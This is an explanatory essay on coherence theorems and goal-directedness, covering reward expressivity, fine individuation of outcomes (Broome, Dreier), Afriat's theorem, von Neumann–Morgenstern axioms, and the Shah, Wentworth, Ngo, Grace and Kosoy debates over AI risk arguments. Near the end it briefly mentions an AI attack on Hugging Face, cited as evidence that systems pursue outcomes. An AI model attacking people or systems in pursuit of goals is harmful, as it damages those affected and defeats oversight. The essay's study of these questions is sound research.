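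Byrnes also considered whether the real world is like this. As far as physicists know, the basic laws of motion preserve information, so every action leaves some trace. A wish never to use one's little finger could in principle be restated as a wish about the exact positions and speeds of air molecules in 2050. He thought this was an irrelevant technicality, because many routes lead to the same outcome at any level of detail that people can measure. For example, someone who cares what a ledger says in 2050 can do anything for 25 years and then alter the ledger. Wentworth agreed, and added that his theorem assumes an agent that observes the whole state, while no real agent observes the world in such detail.

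Another reader asked what happens if the agent also cares about the state at some earlier time, since later states could record it. Wentworth answered that the theorem extends to a few rewards, provided that long stretches without reward separate them.

A richer state also makes the "each action in exactly one state" task expressible. In the earlier example of an agent that alternates between two states, the state can also include the agent's previous action. If the agent then gets a reward of 1 for choosing a different action from last time, exactly two patterns earn the most reward, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 2, 1, and these are the two acceptable policies. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, credit a simple construction of this kind to Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification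 Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for reward machines, which decide the reward using a small memory of past events. In a two-state example, reward machines can produce an ordering of policies that no ordinary reward can.

At the far end, the reward may depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues show that any utility function u on histories can then be converted into step-by-step rewards. After history h, the next step earns

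u(h with the new step added) − u(h).

Without discounting, these differences add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. An agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute this kind of reward, because the reward can depend on everything that has happened.

### Weighting rewards instead of excluding them

Since every policy is optimal for some reward on states and actions, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, ask how many rewards a policy is optimal for. They compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. One draws a reward and then picks a policy that is optimal for it, and the other picks any deterministic policy with equal probability. The coherence of a policy is the ratio

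P(policy, if we draw a reward first) / P(policy, if we draw policies directly).

A coherence of 1 means that a policy is as common among optimal policies as among all policies. In one version, every transition has a random reward between −1 and 1. Another version favours simple rewards by giving random rewards to only some transitions and 0 to the rest.

The table gives each policy's coherence in the two-room example when random rewards are assigned to rooms, to all four moves, or to one move chosen at random. Ties are shared equally.

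| Policy | Rewards on rooms | Rewards on all four moves | Reward on one move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Left | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Go-Right | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Pacer | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Sitter | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Pacer was meant to resemble a robot that twitches without a purpose. Its coherence is 0 when rewards depend on rooms, but it has the highest coherence of any policy when a single move is rewarded, because a positive reward on either switch between rooms makes pacing the best policy. The measure never gives all policies the same score, so it avoids the universal result, but the scores depend on which rewards we draw and how often.

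Xu, Ngo and Soto tested the measure in 10,000 random deterministic environments with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every state had an action that left the agent where it was. Half of the policies were optimal for a random simple reward and half were random. They trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart without seeing the reward. The most informative feature was how often a policy stayed put forever, which random policies did more often. This fits Sitter's low scores in the two rooms. The next most informative was how many onward moves were available from the states a policy visited. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, according to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024).

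The classifiers couldn't tell policies that were optimal for simple rewards from policies that were optimal for rewards on every transition. In less structured environments, even the difference between optimal and random policies nearly disappeared. Xu, Ngo and Soto drew 10,000 rewards for an environment with random transition probabilities, and the most common optimal policy came up between one and three times, about as often as if they had drawn policies directly. This is weak evidence that the optimal policies were evenly spread, because with about a million policies, 10,000 draws would contain few repeats even if some policies were several times as likely as others.

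A follow-up, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, used a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers passengers. It compared 50 policies trained on rewards for final states only, as in the toy theorem, with 50 trained on rewards for all transitions. The best classifiers distinguished the two groups well. They also rated good taxi policies lower after random changes to 70 or 80 of their actions had left them stuck in loops. But ratings of policies trained on the ordinary taxi reward rose until about 10,000 episodes of training and then fell, although the later policies were presumably no less directed at delivering passengers. The classifiers were trained on policies with 1,000 episodes of training, so they may partly have detected training length.

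## The same difficulty in decision theory and economics

Economists and philosophers faced the same problem in their theories of rational choice before anyone tried to infer rewards from behaviour. These theories treat a rational person as someone whose choices maximise a utility function, and defenders of the theories want them to rule out some choices as irrational. But if utility can depend on every detail of an outcome, including which other options were available, any choices maximise some utility function, just as any policy does when utilities are defined on whole histories. A constant utility function, if allowed, fits everyone's choices, just as a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

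### Splitting an outcome in two

John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) begins by distinguishing two kinds of followers of David Hume. Both believe that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Extreme Humeans believe that no combination of preferences is irrational either, while moderate Humeans believe that some are. The moderates' simplest example is preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates *transitivity*.

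Maurice, a character in that chapter and in Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991), seems to be a reasonable person who fails this test. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives his reasons. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. (Choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into it.) Writing A ≻ B for "he prefers A to B", his preferences are

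Home ≻ Rome ≻ Mountains ≻ Home.

The usual defence of Maurice is that "home" covers two outcomes. Staying at home when the alternative was Rome is pleasant, and staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering is cowardly. With the alternative in brackets, the cycle becomes an ordinary ranking:

Home (Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ Mountains ≻ Home (Mountains).

Philosophers call this *fine individuation*, and it is sometimes clearly right. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, repeats an example from Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and the small apple over the big one. The guest makes the last choice only out of politeness, so a good description of the outcomes has to include manners.

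However, the same method removes any cycle. If each option is labelled with the alternative to it, three options form three pairs and give six labelled outcomes, each of which appears in only one pair. No two choices then have an outcome in common, so they can't conflict. There are 2⁴⁵ ways to choose from every pair of ten options, and only about one in ten million of them is transitive without labels, while all of them are with labels. In the dispute over Dewey's proof, the participant who assigned utilities to each combination of offer and choice was using this method.

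Filipović's example of someone who shouldn't benefit from splitting outcomes is Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen shares when the alternative is Renault, but he likes the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. His preferences become transitive, like Maurice's, if buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault and buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen count as different outcomes.

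The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose Herb holds Renault shares and will pay £1 for each swap he likes. He swaps Renault for Fiat, Fiat for Volkswagen and Volkswagen for Renault, and ends up with Renault again, £3 poorer. But this is a loss only if the Renault shares at the end are the same outcome as those at the beginning. If the labels count, Herb now has "Renault instead of Volkswagen", which he didn't have before, and he paid £3 for it. So we can't use money pumps to decide how finely to describe outcomes, because, as Filipović notes, they already assume a description in terms of ordinary tradable goods. Herb can't defend his swaps this way, since he says he cares only about returns, but someone who cared about the labels could.

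### Broome's requirements of indifference

Broome's conclusion is that transitivity is empty unless rationality sometimes requires us to ignore a difference between outcomes. He proposes two ways to do this:

- The *principle of individuation* counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- The *requirement of indifference* allows any description, however fine, but demands indifference between outcomes that don't differ in such a way.

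Both proposals rule out Herb's preferences, assuming that the alternative to an investment is no reason to value it differently. Under the principle of individuation, the two Fiats are one outcome, so his preferences are cyclic again. Under the requirement of indifference, they remain two outcomes that Herb must rank equally, but he ranks Fiat (Renault) at the top and Fiat (Volkswagen) at the bottom. Broome regards the two proposals as essentially one condition.

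A Humean can accept neither, because each rules out a particular preference regardless of the person's other preferences. In a passage that Mamou quotes, Broome says the Humean must accept "that rationality does not constrain practical preferences", meaning preferences between options a person could actually face. The moderate Humean must then become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

Whether Maurice is rational now depends on whether refusing the mountains is cowardly. If it is, one way of staying at home is better than the other, which for Broome justifies a preference between them.

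Filipović tests this answer by changing Maurice's reason. If Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly after turning down a trip to real ones. To decide whether feeling silly justifies splitting the outcome, we would have to know whether it makes staying at home worse in a way that matters, but we were supposed to use the criterion to determine that. And if feeling silly does justify splitting the outcome, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't.

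This is a gap in Broome's positive proposal, but it weakens his argument against the moderate Humean much less, because that argument needs only the claim that we can't use consistency to determine which differences matter. Filipović's case is, if anything, more evidence for that claim.

### Dreier's preferences about impossible choices

James Dreier defended the moderate Humean in 1996. He lets Maurice treat staying home when the alternative is Rome, or Home (Rome), as a separate outcome, but requires his preferences over such outcomes to be transitive. Since Maurice prefers Home (Rome) to Rome and Rome to Mountains, he must prefer Home (Rome) to Mountains. Nobody could offer him that choice, because once mountaineering is available, the alternative to home is no longer Rome. Dreier calls this a non-practical preference. Maurice can still imagine whether he would stay at home rather than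 climb if there were nothing cowardly about it.

If Maurice would, his preferences are transitive. If he wouldn't, or if he had failed to notice the cycle and doesn't care what the alternatives were, he is irrational. The answer depends on what Maurice himself cares about, so Dreier needs no outside standard of what is worth caring about.

Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Nothing suggests that she would prefer home to the mountains, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her preferences seem just as sensible.

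Dreier has a reply to this case, which is to split Rome instead of home:

Rome (Mountains) ≻ Mountains ≻ Home ≻ Rome (Home).

The question for Mauricette is then whether she would prefer Rome to home if she weren't homesick, and she probably would. Mamou expects this kind of reply and complains that people would have to check a great many imaginary choices to count as rational. Even three options give fifteen pairs of labelled outcomes, of which a person can face only three. Ten options give 4,005 pairs, of which a person can face 45.

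Herb is a harder case for Dreier. As Filipović points out, Herb may well have all the imaginary preferences he needs to pass the test. He might sincerely rank Fiat (Renault) above both Volkswagen and Fiat (Volkswagen). He would then pass, although his actual choices would remain cyclical. Anyone with cyclical choices could pass in the same way.

Dreier shows that transitivity can rule out some states of mind. A second version of Herb, who admits on reflection that the Fiat is the same option whatever the alternative, is irrational by his own standards. But Dreier's test can't rule out a pattern of choices, because the imaginary preferences that would make the pattern irrational never show up in behaviour. Someone who sees only Herb's trades therefore can't show that he is irrational, though questioning him might. Broome's claim survives because it was about practical preferences.

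Mamou thinks decision theory assumes a description that contains everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory should determine which descriptions are correct. Until someone supplies that theory, Herb's case stays unresolved, because the pairing is relevant to him. Filipović suggests giving up fine individuation and accepting that transitivity is not a universal requirement. Transitivity could then apply to Herb as an investor but not to Maurice on holiday, though someone would have to specify the domains in which it applies.

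### Constant utility and Afriat's theorem

If a consumer's utility is 7 for every basket of goods, every basket maximises it, including the empty one, just as every policy is optimal under a constant reward.

Economists exclude this case by assuming *local nonsatiation*, which means that for any basket there is a strictly better one as close to it as we like, usually one with a little more of something. The preference must be strict because a constant utility also meets the weaker condition that more is "at least weakly preferred to less", which is how Andrews (2026) describes local nonsatiation in *Revealed Rationality*.

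Afriat's theorem, from 1967, identifies exactly which purchases the stronger condition rules out. Suppose that at prices pₜ a consumer buys the basket xₜ. Its cost, pₜ·xₜ, is each price times the quantity bought, added up. The purchase reveals a preference for xₜ over another chosen basket xₛ if the consumer could have afforded xₛ at the time:

pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ.

A chain of such comparisons also counts. The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP, then requires that

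if the purchases reveal a preference for xₜ over xₛ, then pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ.

In words, the preferred basket xₜ must have cost at least as much as xₛ when the consumer bought xₛ. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave, increasing utility function makes every purchase the best affordable one.

One direction is easy to see. Suppose xₜ is at least as good as xₛ, but cost less than xₛ when the consumer bought xₛ. By local nonsatiation, some basket is strictly better than xₜ and close enough to it to be affordable too. That basket is also better than xₛ, so xₛ was not the best choice.

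A shopper can violate GARP with two goods and two weekly budgets of £5. In week 1, an apple costs £1 and a loaf costs £2. In week 2, an apple costs £2 and a loaf costs £1.

| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X: 1 apple, 2 loaves | £5 (bought) | £4 |
| Y: 2 apples, 1 loaf | £4 | £5 (bought) |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought Y and spent the remaining £1 on a third apple. If more is better, that larger basket is better than Y, and since the shopper chose X over it, X must be better than Y. In week 2 the shopper could have bought X and a third loaf, so by the same reasoning Y must be better than X. No utility function that increases with the quantities can therefore account for both choices, though a constant one can, because it makes every basket equally good.

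An efficiency index measures the size of a violation by how far budgets must shrink to remove it. At £4, four fifths of the original budget, the rejected basket is no longer strictly cheaper in either week, so the shopper's index is 0.8. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which the language model GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on budgeting tasks, better than human subjects in similar experiments. He adds that these tests used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. This matters because purchases can satisfy GARP just because the budgets allow no violation. One purchase can never violate it, and neither can any number of purchases at the same prices. A violation requires overlapping budgets, each allowing some basket that the other excludes.

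Fine individuation can also make the shopper's purchases consistent with maximizing utility. In both weeks the shopper bought more of whichever good was more expensive, as someone who enjoyed serving expensive food would. If "a loaf at £2" and "a loaf at £1" are different goods, a utility function that increases with every quantity fits both purchases. So for the theorem to rule out any pattern of purchases, economists must exclude constant utility and also assume that the goods and the shopper's tastes are the same in both weeks.

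Passing the test says little about what a shopper wants. Suppose someone else buys Y in week 1 and X in week 2, spending £4 each time. This satisfies GARP, and at least two utility functions fit it:

- apples × loaves,
- the smaller of apples + 2 × loaves and 2 × apples + loaves.

The two functions rank other baskets differently. The product gives four apples and no bread a utility of 0, and one of each a utility of 1. The other function gives these baskets utilities of 4 and 3, which reverses the order.

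Andrews makes the same point about language models. He proposes penalising them during training for violating GARP and similar conditions on beliefs and on choices under uncertainty. A penalty of zero would guarantee that some objective fits the model's answers to the test problems, but would not show which one. A model could satisfy all the conditions and still have terrible beliefs and goals, so he treats coherence as a supplement to other training signals.

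### What von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about gambles, and Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out four axioms from which results of this kind follow:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, a gamble between A and C beats B when A is likely enough, and loses to B when C is likely enough.
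- Independence: if A ≻ B, this remains so after both are mixed with the same chance of C.

An agent that obeys these axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. This is a substantial result for gambles. We can assign the best of three outcomes a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, the middle outcome has a utility of 0.6. The agent must then prefer the middle outcome to a fair coin toss between the other two, and the three utilities also determine its preferences between all other gambles on these outcomes.

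The theorem takes the list of outcomes as given, though, and doesn't limit what counts as an outcome or which outcomes the agent may value. Suppose the robot in the two rooms starts in Left, its moves are certain, and each outcome is a whole twenty-step history. It never faces a gamble, so continuity and independence don't constrain its choices. Those choices only have to fit some ranking of the 1,048,576 possible histories, and adding up the policy's indicator reward over each history always provides one. If a door jammed at random, the robot would face gambles, but the same ranking would still work. The axioms could rule something out only if the robot also had preferences about gambles that the rooms never offer, which are much like Maurice's imaginary holidays.

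Bales therefore separates the claim that advanced AI systems will behave as if maximising expected utility from the claim that knowing this would help us predict their actions. The usual argument for the first claim is that capable systems would avoid money pumps, but this argument is incomplete because nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a risk of outcome C, however small, but it isn't certain to end up worse off.

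### Defending the restrictions

Decision theorists and economists both give their theories content by limiting the utility function. Broome limits which differences between outcomes may affect it. Economists let it depend only on quantities of goods and require that more be better. In the two-room example, if the reward depends only on the room and is not constant, neither Sitter nor Pacer is optimal. None of these limits follows from the idea of maximising, so each needs its own defence.

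The assumption that more is better is easy to defend for groceries, since a shopper can give away a spare loaf, but it is false for doses of a painkiller. The assumption that utility doesn't depend on prices is reasonable for bread but doubtful for champagne. An economist can judge these cases from what people generally know about such goods. Someone who wants to restrict the rewards of an unfamiliar machine may have no comparable knowledge.

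The restrictions also have different purposes. Broome's concerns what it is rational to care about, so someone who violates it is open to criticism. A restriction to rewards on rooms is usually a guess about what a particular agent cares about, so when Pacer violates it, the guess may be wrong. Similarly, the shopper's two purchases of apples and loaves show that the shopper isn't maximising a fixed utility function that increases with the quantities, but they don't show whether the shopper is confused, has changed tastes between the weeks, or likes expensive food.

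## Whether "it maximises some reward" says anything

The constructions suggest a general argument that calling a system a maximiser is empty:

1. Every policy maximises some reward.
2. A description that fits every policy tells us nothing about any of them.
3. So "it maximises some reward" tells us nothing about a policy.

Call this the vacuity argument. The conclusion follows from the premises, so what remains is whether each premise is true.

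### Testing the premises

The first premise, that every policy is optimal for some reward function, holds without ties for deterministic policies if the reward may depend on whole histories. If the reward depends only on which room a robot is in, or if the robot tosses a coin before every move, the premise may hold only because it allows trivial rewards, under which all policies tie. Relying on the premise therefore means accepting either rewards that depend on whole histories or ties between policies.

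The second premise is about evidence. Suppose an observer thinks the robot's policy is equally likely to be Pacer, Sitter, Go-Left or Go-Right, at 25 per cent each. Learning that the policy is optimal for some reward on rooms and actions wouldn't change these probabilities, because that would be true whichever policy the robot had.

Suppose the observer hears instead that an engineer drew the four rewards at random between −1 and 1 and gave the robot the optimal policy. Sitter is still optimal for some rewards, but its probability drops to about 3 per cent.

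So the second premise is true of the bare statement that a suitable reward exists, but not of a statement about how the policy came about, even if that statement leaves every policy possible. People who call a trained system a maximiser are often making a claim about its training, and the vacuity argument doesn't apply to that claim.

### What Shah concluded

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shares the first premise but uses a weaker second one. A 2019 reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, sets out his reasoning: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not imply being goal-directed. The second premise needs only one example of behaviour that is not goal-directed, and Shah gives three: the twitching robot, the agent that picks actions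 beginning with A, and the agent that follows a random table.

He writes that if we know only that an agent can be modelled as maximising some expected utility, "it is not possible to conclude that an agent is goal-driven".

Shah was answering the argument that a very capable agent would correct any inconsistency we could notice, that we should therefore model it as an expected utility maximiser, and that such maximisers are dangerous if their utility function is even slightly wrong. He replied that this would make every possible behaviour dangerous, since every behaviour maximises some utility function. Small errors also need not matter. If a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, wrongly giving 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe would not cause a catastrophe. The usual worry is about errors in high-level matters such as what people value, and it applies to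 a much narrower class of utility functions.

Shah argues that a twitching robot could be intelligent, at least in principle. It might contain an accurate model of the world and know how to bring about different outcomes, even though nothing in that model affects what it does.

He also limits his conclusion. He relies on an intuitive notion of goal-directed behaviour and doesn't define it formally. He fully agrees that nobody would build the strange agents in his examples, but points out that this is a fact about builders and doesn't follow from the theorems. He expects an agent that maximises a utility function explicitly represented inside it to behave in a goal-driven way most of the time, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple.

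A year later Shah wrote that the point of the post was that the arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions rather than provable theorems, not that they are wrong. He thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents anyway.

Shah's post criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. One reviewer doubted that Yudkowsky had made the claim Shah refuted, that an expected utility maximiser must have goals. On the reviewer's reading, Yudkowsky claimed only the converse, that an agent with goals must be an expected utility maximiser. Shah replied that readers came away believing that maximisers must have goals, whether or not anyone had said so. If the reviewer is right, the theorem and Yudkowsky's claim are compatible, and anyone who wants to predict goal-directed behaviour still has to show that the agent has goals.

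### Conclusions that go too far

Attributing a particular reward to a system can still be informative. "This robot maximises time in Right" rules out three of the four policies and predicts that the robot will change its choices if someone crosses its wires. Even "this robot maximises its number of switches" rules out three of the four, so it is uninformative only to someone who already knows the policy.

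*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues (2024) that takes account of this. Under the definition, a decision is goal-directed with respect to a given utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that it optimises that function. Pacer scores badly if the function is time spent in Left, and perfectly if it is the number of switches. An observer who chooses the function after watching the robot can therefore always find one that gives a perfect score.

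The chess program is a harder case. The February 2026 post *Chess bots do not have goals* accepts that "trying to win" predicts such a program's legal moves very well, but denies that winning is its goal. The program doesn't seek out more games, bait weaker opponents into mistakes or protest when an opponent makes an illegal move. The post argues that many utility functions agree with "trying to win" on legal chess moves, but only a few of them still look like "trying to win" in the wider world, and training on chess gives no reason to expect one of those few.

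A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, replied that chess programs are safe because they can do so little, not because they lack goals. The post's author answered that narrow training matters more than the number of possible outputs. On this view, a language model trained to play chess could become good at it without developing any desire to win.

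The chess program's failure to start another game or distract its opponent is weak evidence about its goal, because an ordinary chess program has no action that would do either. It would behave the same way whatever goal it had outside chess. But the post is right that we can't tell from its play how to extend the goal beyond chess.

The vacuity argument also doesn't show that claims about restricted rewards are empty, because it applies only to descriptions that fit every policy. "It maximises some reward that depends only on the room and isn't constant" names no particular reward, but it is false of both Sitter and Pacer. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on final states likewise rules out half of all policies in the two rooms.

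The constructions also don't show that a system has no goals. A person walking to a shop for milk maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to each step they actually take, and may still want milk. Shah's examples show that a system can be a maximiser in the weak sense without having a goal. Showing that a particular system lacks goals would require evidence about that system, such as how it responds when its usual route is blocked.

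### What counts as an outcome

Shah stated that all behaviour can be rationalised as maximising expected utility, and Wentworth called this wildly misleading. He describes a coherence theorem as starting from some notion of outcomes and resources and deriving a utility function from it. Every system fits only if we choose a trivial notion of outcome, such as the whole history of the universe. With an ordinary notion, the theorems yield claims that could be false. He expects them to yield substantial predictions about a bacterium that swims in search of food with limited energy. If those predictions failed, we would learn something about the bacterium or the pressures that shaped it.

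Shah agreed that the theorems have content once you specify the limited resource and assume that the system cares about other things it can use the resource to get. He had meant to criticise arguments that don't add such assumptions.

Wentworth also argued that the appeal to whole histories works less well when we know a system's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations that never arise. Shah accepted this too, perhaps too readily, since his own construction already covers what the policy would do after every possible history and still succeeds. Counterfactual behaviour constrains the utility function only if the same outcome appears in more than one choice.

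Take three complete histories, A, B and C. A robot chooses A over B, but it also chooses a coin toss between B and C over a coin toss between A and C. The first choice requires u(A) > u(B). The other requires

½u(B) + ½u(C) > ½u(A) + ½u(C),

which means u(B) > u(A). No utility function on the three histories fits both choices, so the claim that this robot maximises expected utility is false, even though outcomes are whole histories. Labelling each history with the offer, as in fine individuation, would remove the contradiction. Wentworth's point therefore holds if we decide in advance that the offer is not part of the outcome.

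Richard Ngo thought this decision was the main difficulty. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), he considers two ways to define coherence for an agent that acts over time, one using preferences over states of the world and the other using preferences over whole trajectories of states and actions. His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's preferences are over states, they have paid $150 to end up where they started, but if their preferences are over trajectories, they may have wanted a round trip.

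If preferences are over trajectories, any observed sequence of actions is coherent. If they are over states, the definition excludes reasonable goals. Someone might want at least one person to read their book in every year of the next thousand, and no single year's state need record whether this happened. Defining preferences over states doesn't fully avoid the vacuity problem either, Ngo argues:

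- An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything, so we have to exclude too much indifference.
- An agent with incomplete information can do anything if its prior beliefs are strange enough, so we have to require reasonable beliefs.
- The traveller never returns to exactly the same state. They are older and perhaps sunburnt, and they remember the trip, so we have to decide which differences to ignore.

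Each repair requires a judgement that no coherence theorem provides. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the post's general argument.

A commenter tried to fix the formal version by treating two trajectories as the same outcome if no person, company or other optimising process in our world would distinguish between them. Nobody cares whether a robot twitches in one random pattern or another, so no utility function on outcomes defined this way could favour one exact pattern. Ngo replied that this definition relies on empirical facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence arguments then add little.

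The proposal does give a definite answer in the two rooms. Suppose utility depends only on how many of twenty steps end in each room. Pacer ends ten steps in each. Utility could be highest for an equal split, but Pacer would then tie with a robot that spends ten steps in Left and the next ten in Right, so pacing can no longer be the only optimal behaviour. Ngo's objection shows that no theorem can determine which outcomes matter, but someone can still choose them beforehand and check whether the robot's behaviour fits.

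### Comparing the length of the reward and the policy

Another response is to keep the wide domain and penalise contrived rewards. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way to score how intelligently a policy pursues a goal. Kosoy (2019), in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, explains that a high score requires the policy to be far more complex than the utility function that accounts for it. An indicator reward is about as complex as its policy, so a policy with no better explanation scores close to zero.

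Krueger objected that a little extra code turns an indicator reward into its policy, so the policy could never be much more complex than the reward. Kosoy answered that this is true of indicator rewards, which is why the framework rules them out, but that other rewards can be much simpler than the policies they explain.

The two rooms are too small to show the difference. Imagine instead a building with 100 rooms, including Left. Each room has 100 buttons, one for every room in the building (including the present one), and an electrician has wired them at random. A robot presses one button at each step. It takes about 7 bits to name one room or one button out of 100, and about 664 bits to list one button for every room. Ignoring the fixed cost of the wording, the lengths are:

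| Policy | Length of policy | Reward | Length of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press whichever button leads to Left | 664 bits | 1 for each step in Left | 7 bits |
| Always press button 1 | 7 bits | 1 for each press of button 1 | 7 bits |
| Press a randomly chosen button for each room | 664 bits | Its indicator reward | 664 bits |
| Press a randomly chosen button for each room | 664 bits | 0 | Almost nothing |

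Only the first row describes what most people would call a goal. The reward is short because it leaves out the wiring, which the policy has to match. Someone with the wiring diagram and the 7-bit reward could work out all 664 bits of the policy. The comparison therefore depends on counting the diagram's length if the policy's description uses it. Otherwise, given unlimited computing time, "do whatever gets to Left" would be a short description of the policy too.

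The last row shows that a large difference in length is a sign of a goal only if most policies would do worse under the reward. The zero reward is far shorter than a random policy's table, but every other policy does equally well under it. Kosoy treats the difference in length as a property of policies with high scores, not as the whole definition.

The criterion can also miss real facts about a system. Suppose engineers train a robot with a counter that adds 1 to its reward for each press of button 1, and it learns to press button 1 everywhere. The robot does maximise presses, as it was trained to do, yet the reward is no shorter than the policy. So a reward shorter than the policy supports the claim that a system has a goal, but the absence of such a reward doesn't refute it.

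### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that this matters less than Shah's readers suppose. Coherence may make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. An agent whose behaviour looks coherent may also be incoherent given its actual preferences and beliefs.

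Part of this disagreement came from the wording of Shah's original title, which said that coherence arguments do not "imply" goal-directed behaviour. In ordinary speech, "imply" can mean "make more likely". The title now uses "entail", which does not have that meaning.

Grace illustrates her argument about internal preferences with two parked cars, each containing a couple. One couple is happy to sit in the car. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple agrees.

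Another example is a program that buys gym memberships for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 for a membership with morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. Some utility function ranks this exact sequence above all others. But if the program really contains a preference for saving money, the waste gives both the program and its makers a reason to change it, and competitors that waste less may replace it.

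Grace guesses that such changes usually make agents more goal-directed. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing its own erratic sequence of trades. She cautions that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. She adds that the pressure might not apply directly to a system with nothing like preferences.

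We can test her guess with a version of Pacer that has two modules, which take turns to control the robot. One module gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends in Left, and the other gets 1 for each step that ends in Right. Every switch also drains the battery, which subtracts 0.1 from their combined total. One of the modules gets its reward at every step, so pacing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to the two together, while never switching is worth 10. If the modules merge and their rewards count equally, the robot becomes Sitter. If the merged robot instead gets 1.2 for Right and 1 for Left, it becomes Go-Right.

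Both robots stop pacing, which supports Grace's claim that internal conflict can predict a change that behaviour alone wouldn't reveal. But only one ends up heading for a particular room. Removing waste doesn't always produce behaviour that looks directed at an outcome, so her guess about the usual direction of change needs evidence about the preferences real systems start with.

Ngo replied that the main thing missing was an account of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser, rather than a stronger probabilistic argument. Grace's definition relies on internal preferences, and she says it isn't obvious what inside a creature counts as one. We know the answer in the modules example because we designed the modules, but in a trained network someone would first have to find their equivalent.

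There is some recent mathematical support for a pressure of this kind. Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, study models that learn to predict sequences of actions and then generate actions on the condition that a goal is reached. Policies made this way have a structural fault that they call "incoherence", a technical term that differs from Grace's. They prove that retraining such a model on its own actions reduces the fault and raises the return. Because the training starts with a given reward, the result shows that training can make a policy serve a reward better, but not that agents without goals acquire them.

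### Whether training removes strange preferences

In 2026 a commenter under Shah's post defended the original argument by appealing to training. One can always say that an agent that pays for each trade in a circle, as Herb does, has an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades. But the commenter argued that reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes would eliminate such preferences, just as natural selection has given animals roughly ranked desires.

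The commenter cited an AI attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a sign that real systems pursue outcomes. (Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, criticises how people have applied instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek similar means such as resources, to that attack.)

Another commenter answered that the argument has to show two things, first that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and then that a highly competent agent of this kind would be dangerous. Shah's point was that the argument needs the first part. Training is a good way to supply it, and this commenter strongly expects powerful future systems to care almost entirely about outcomes. But the first part is still an additional premise about how people build AI systems, and the theorems don't contain it.

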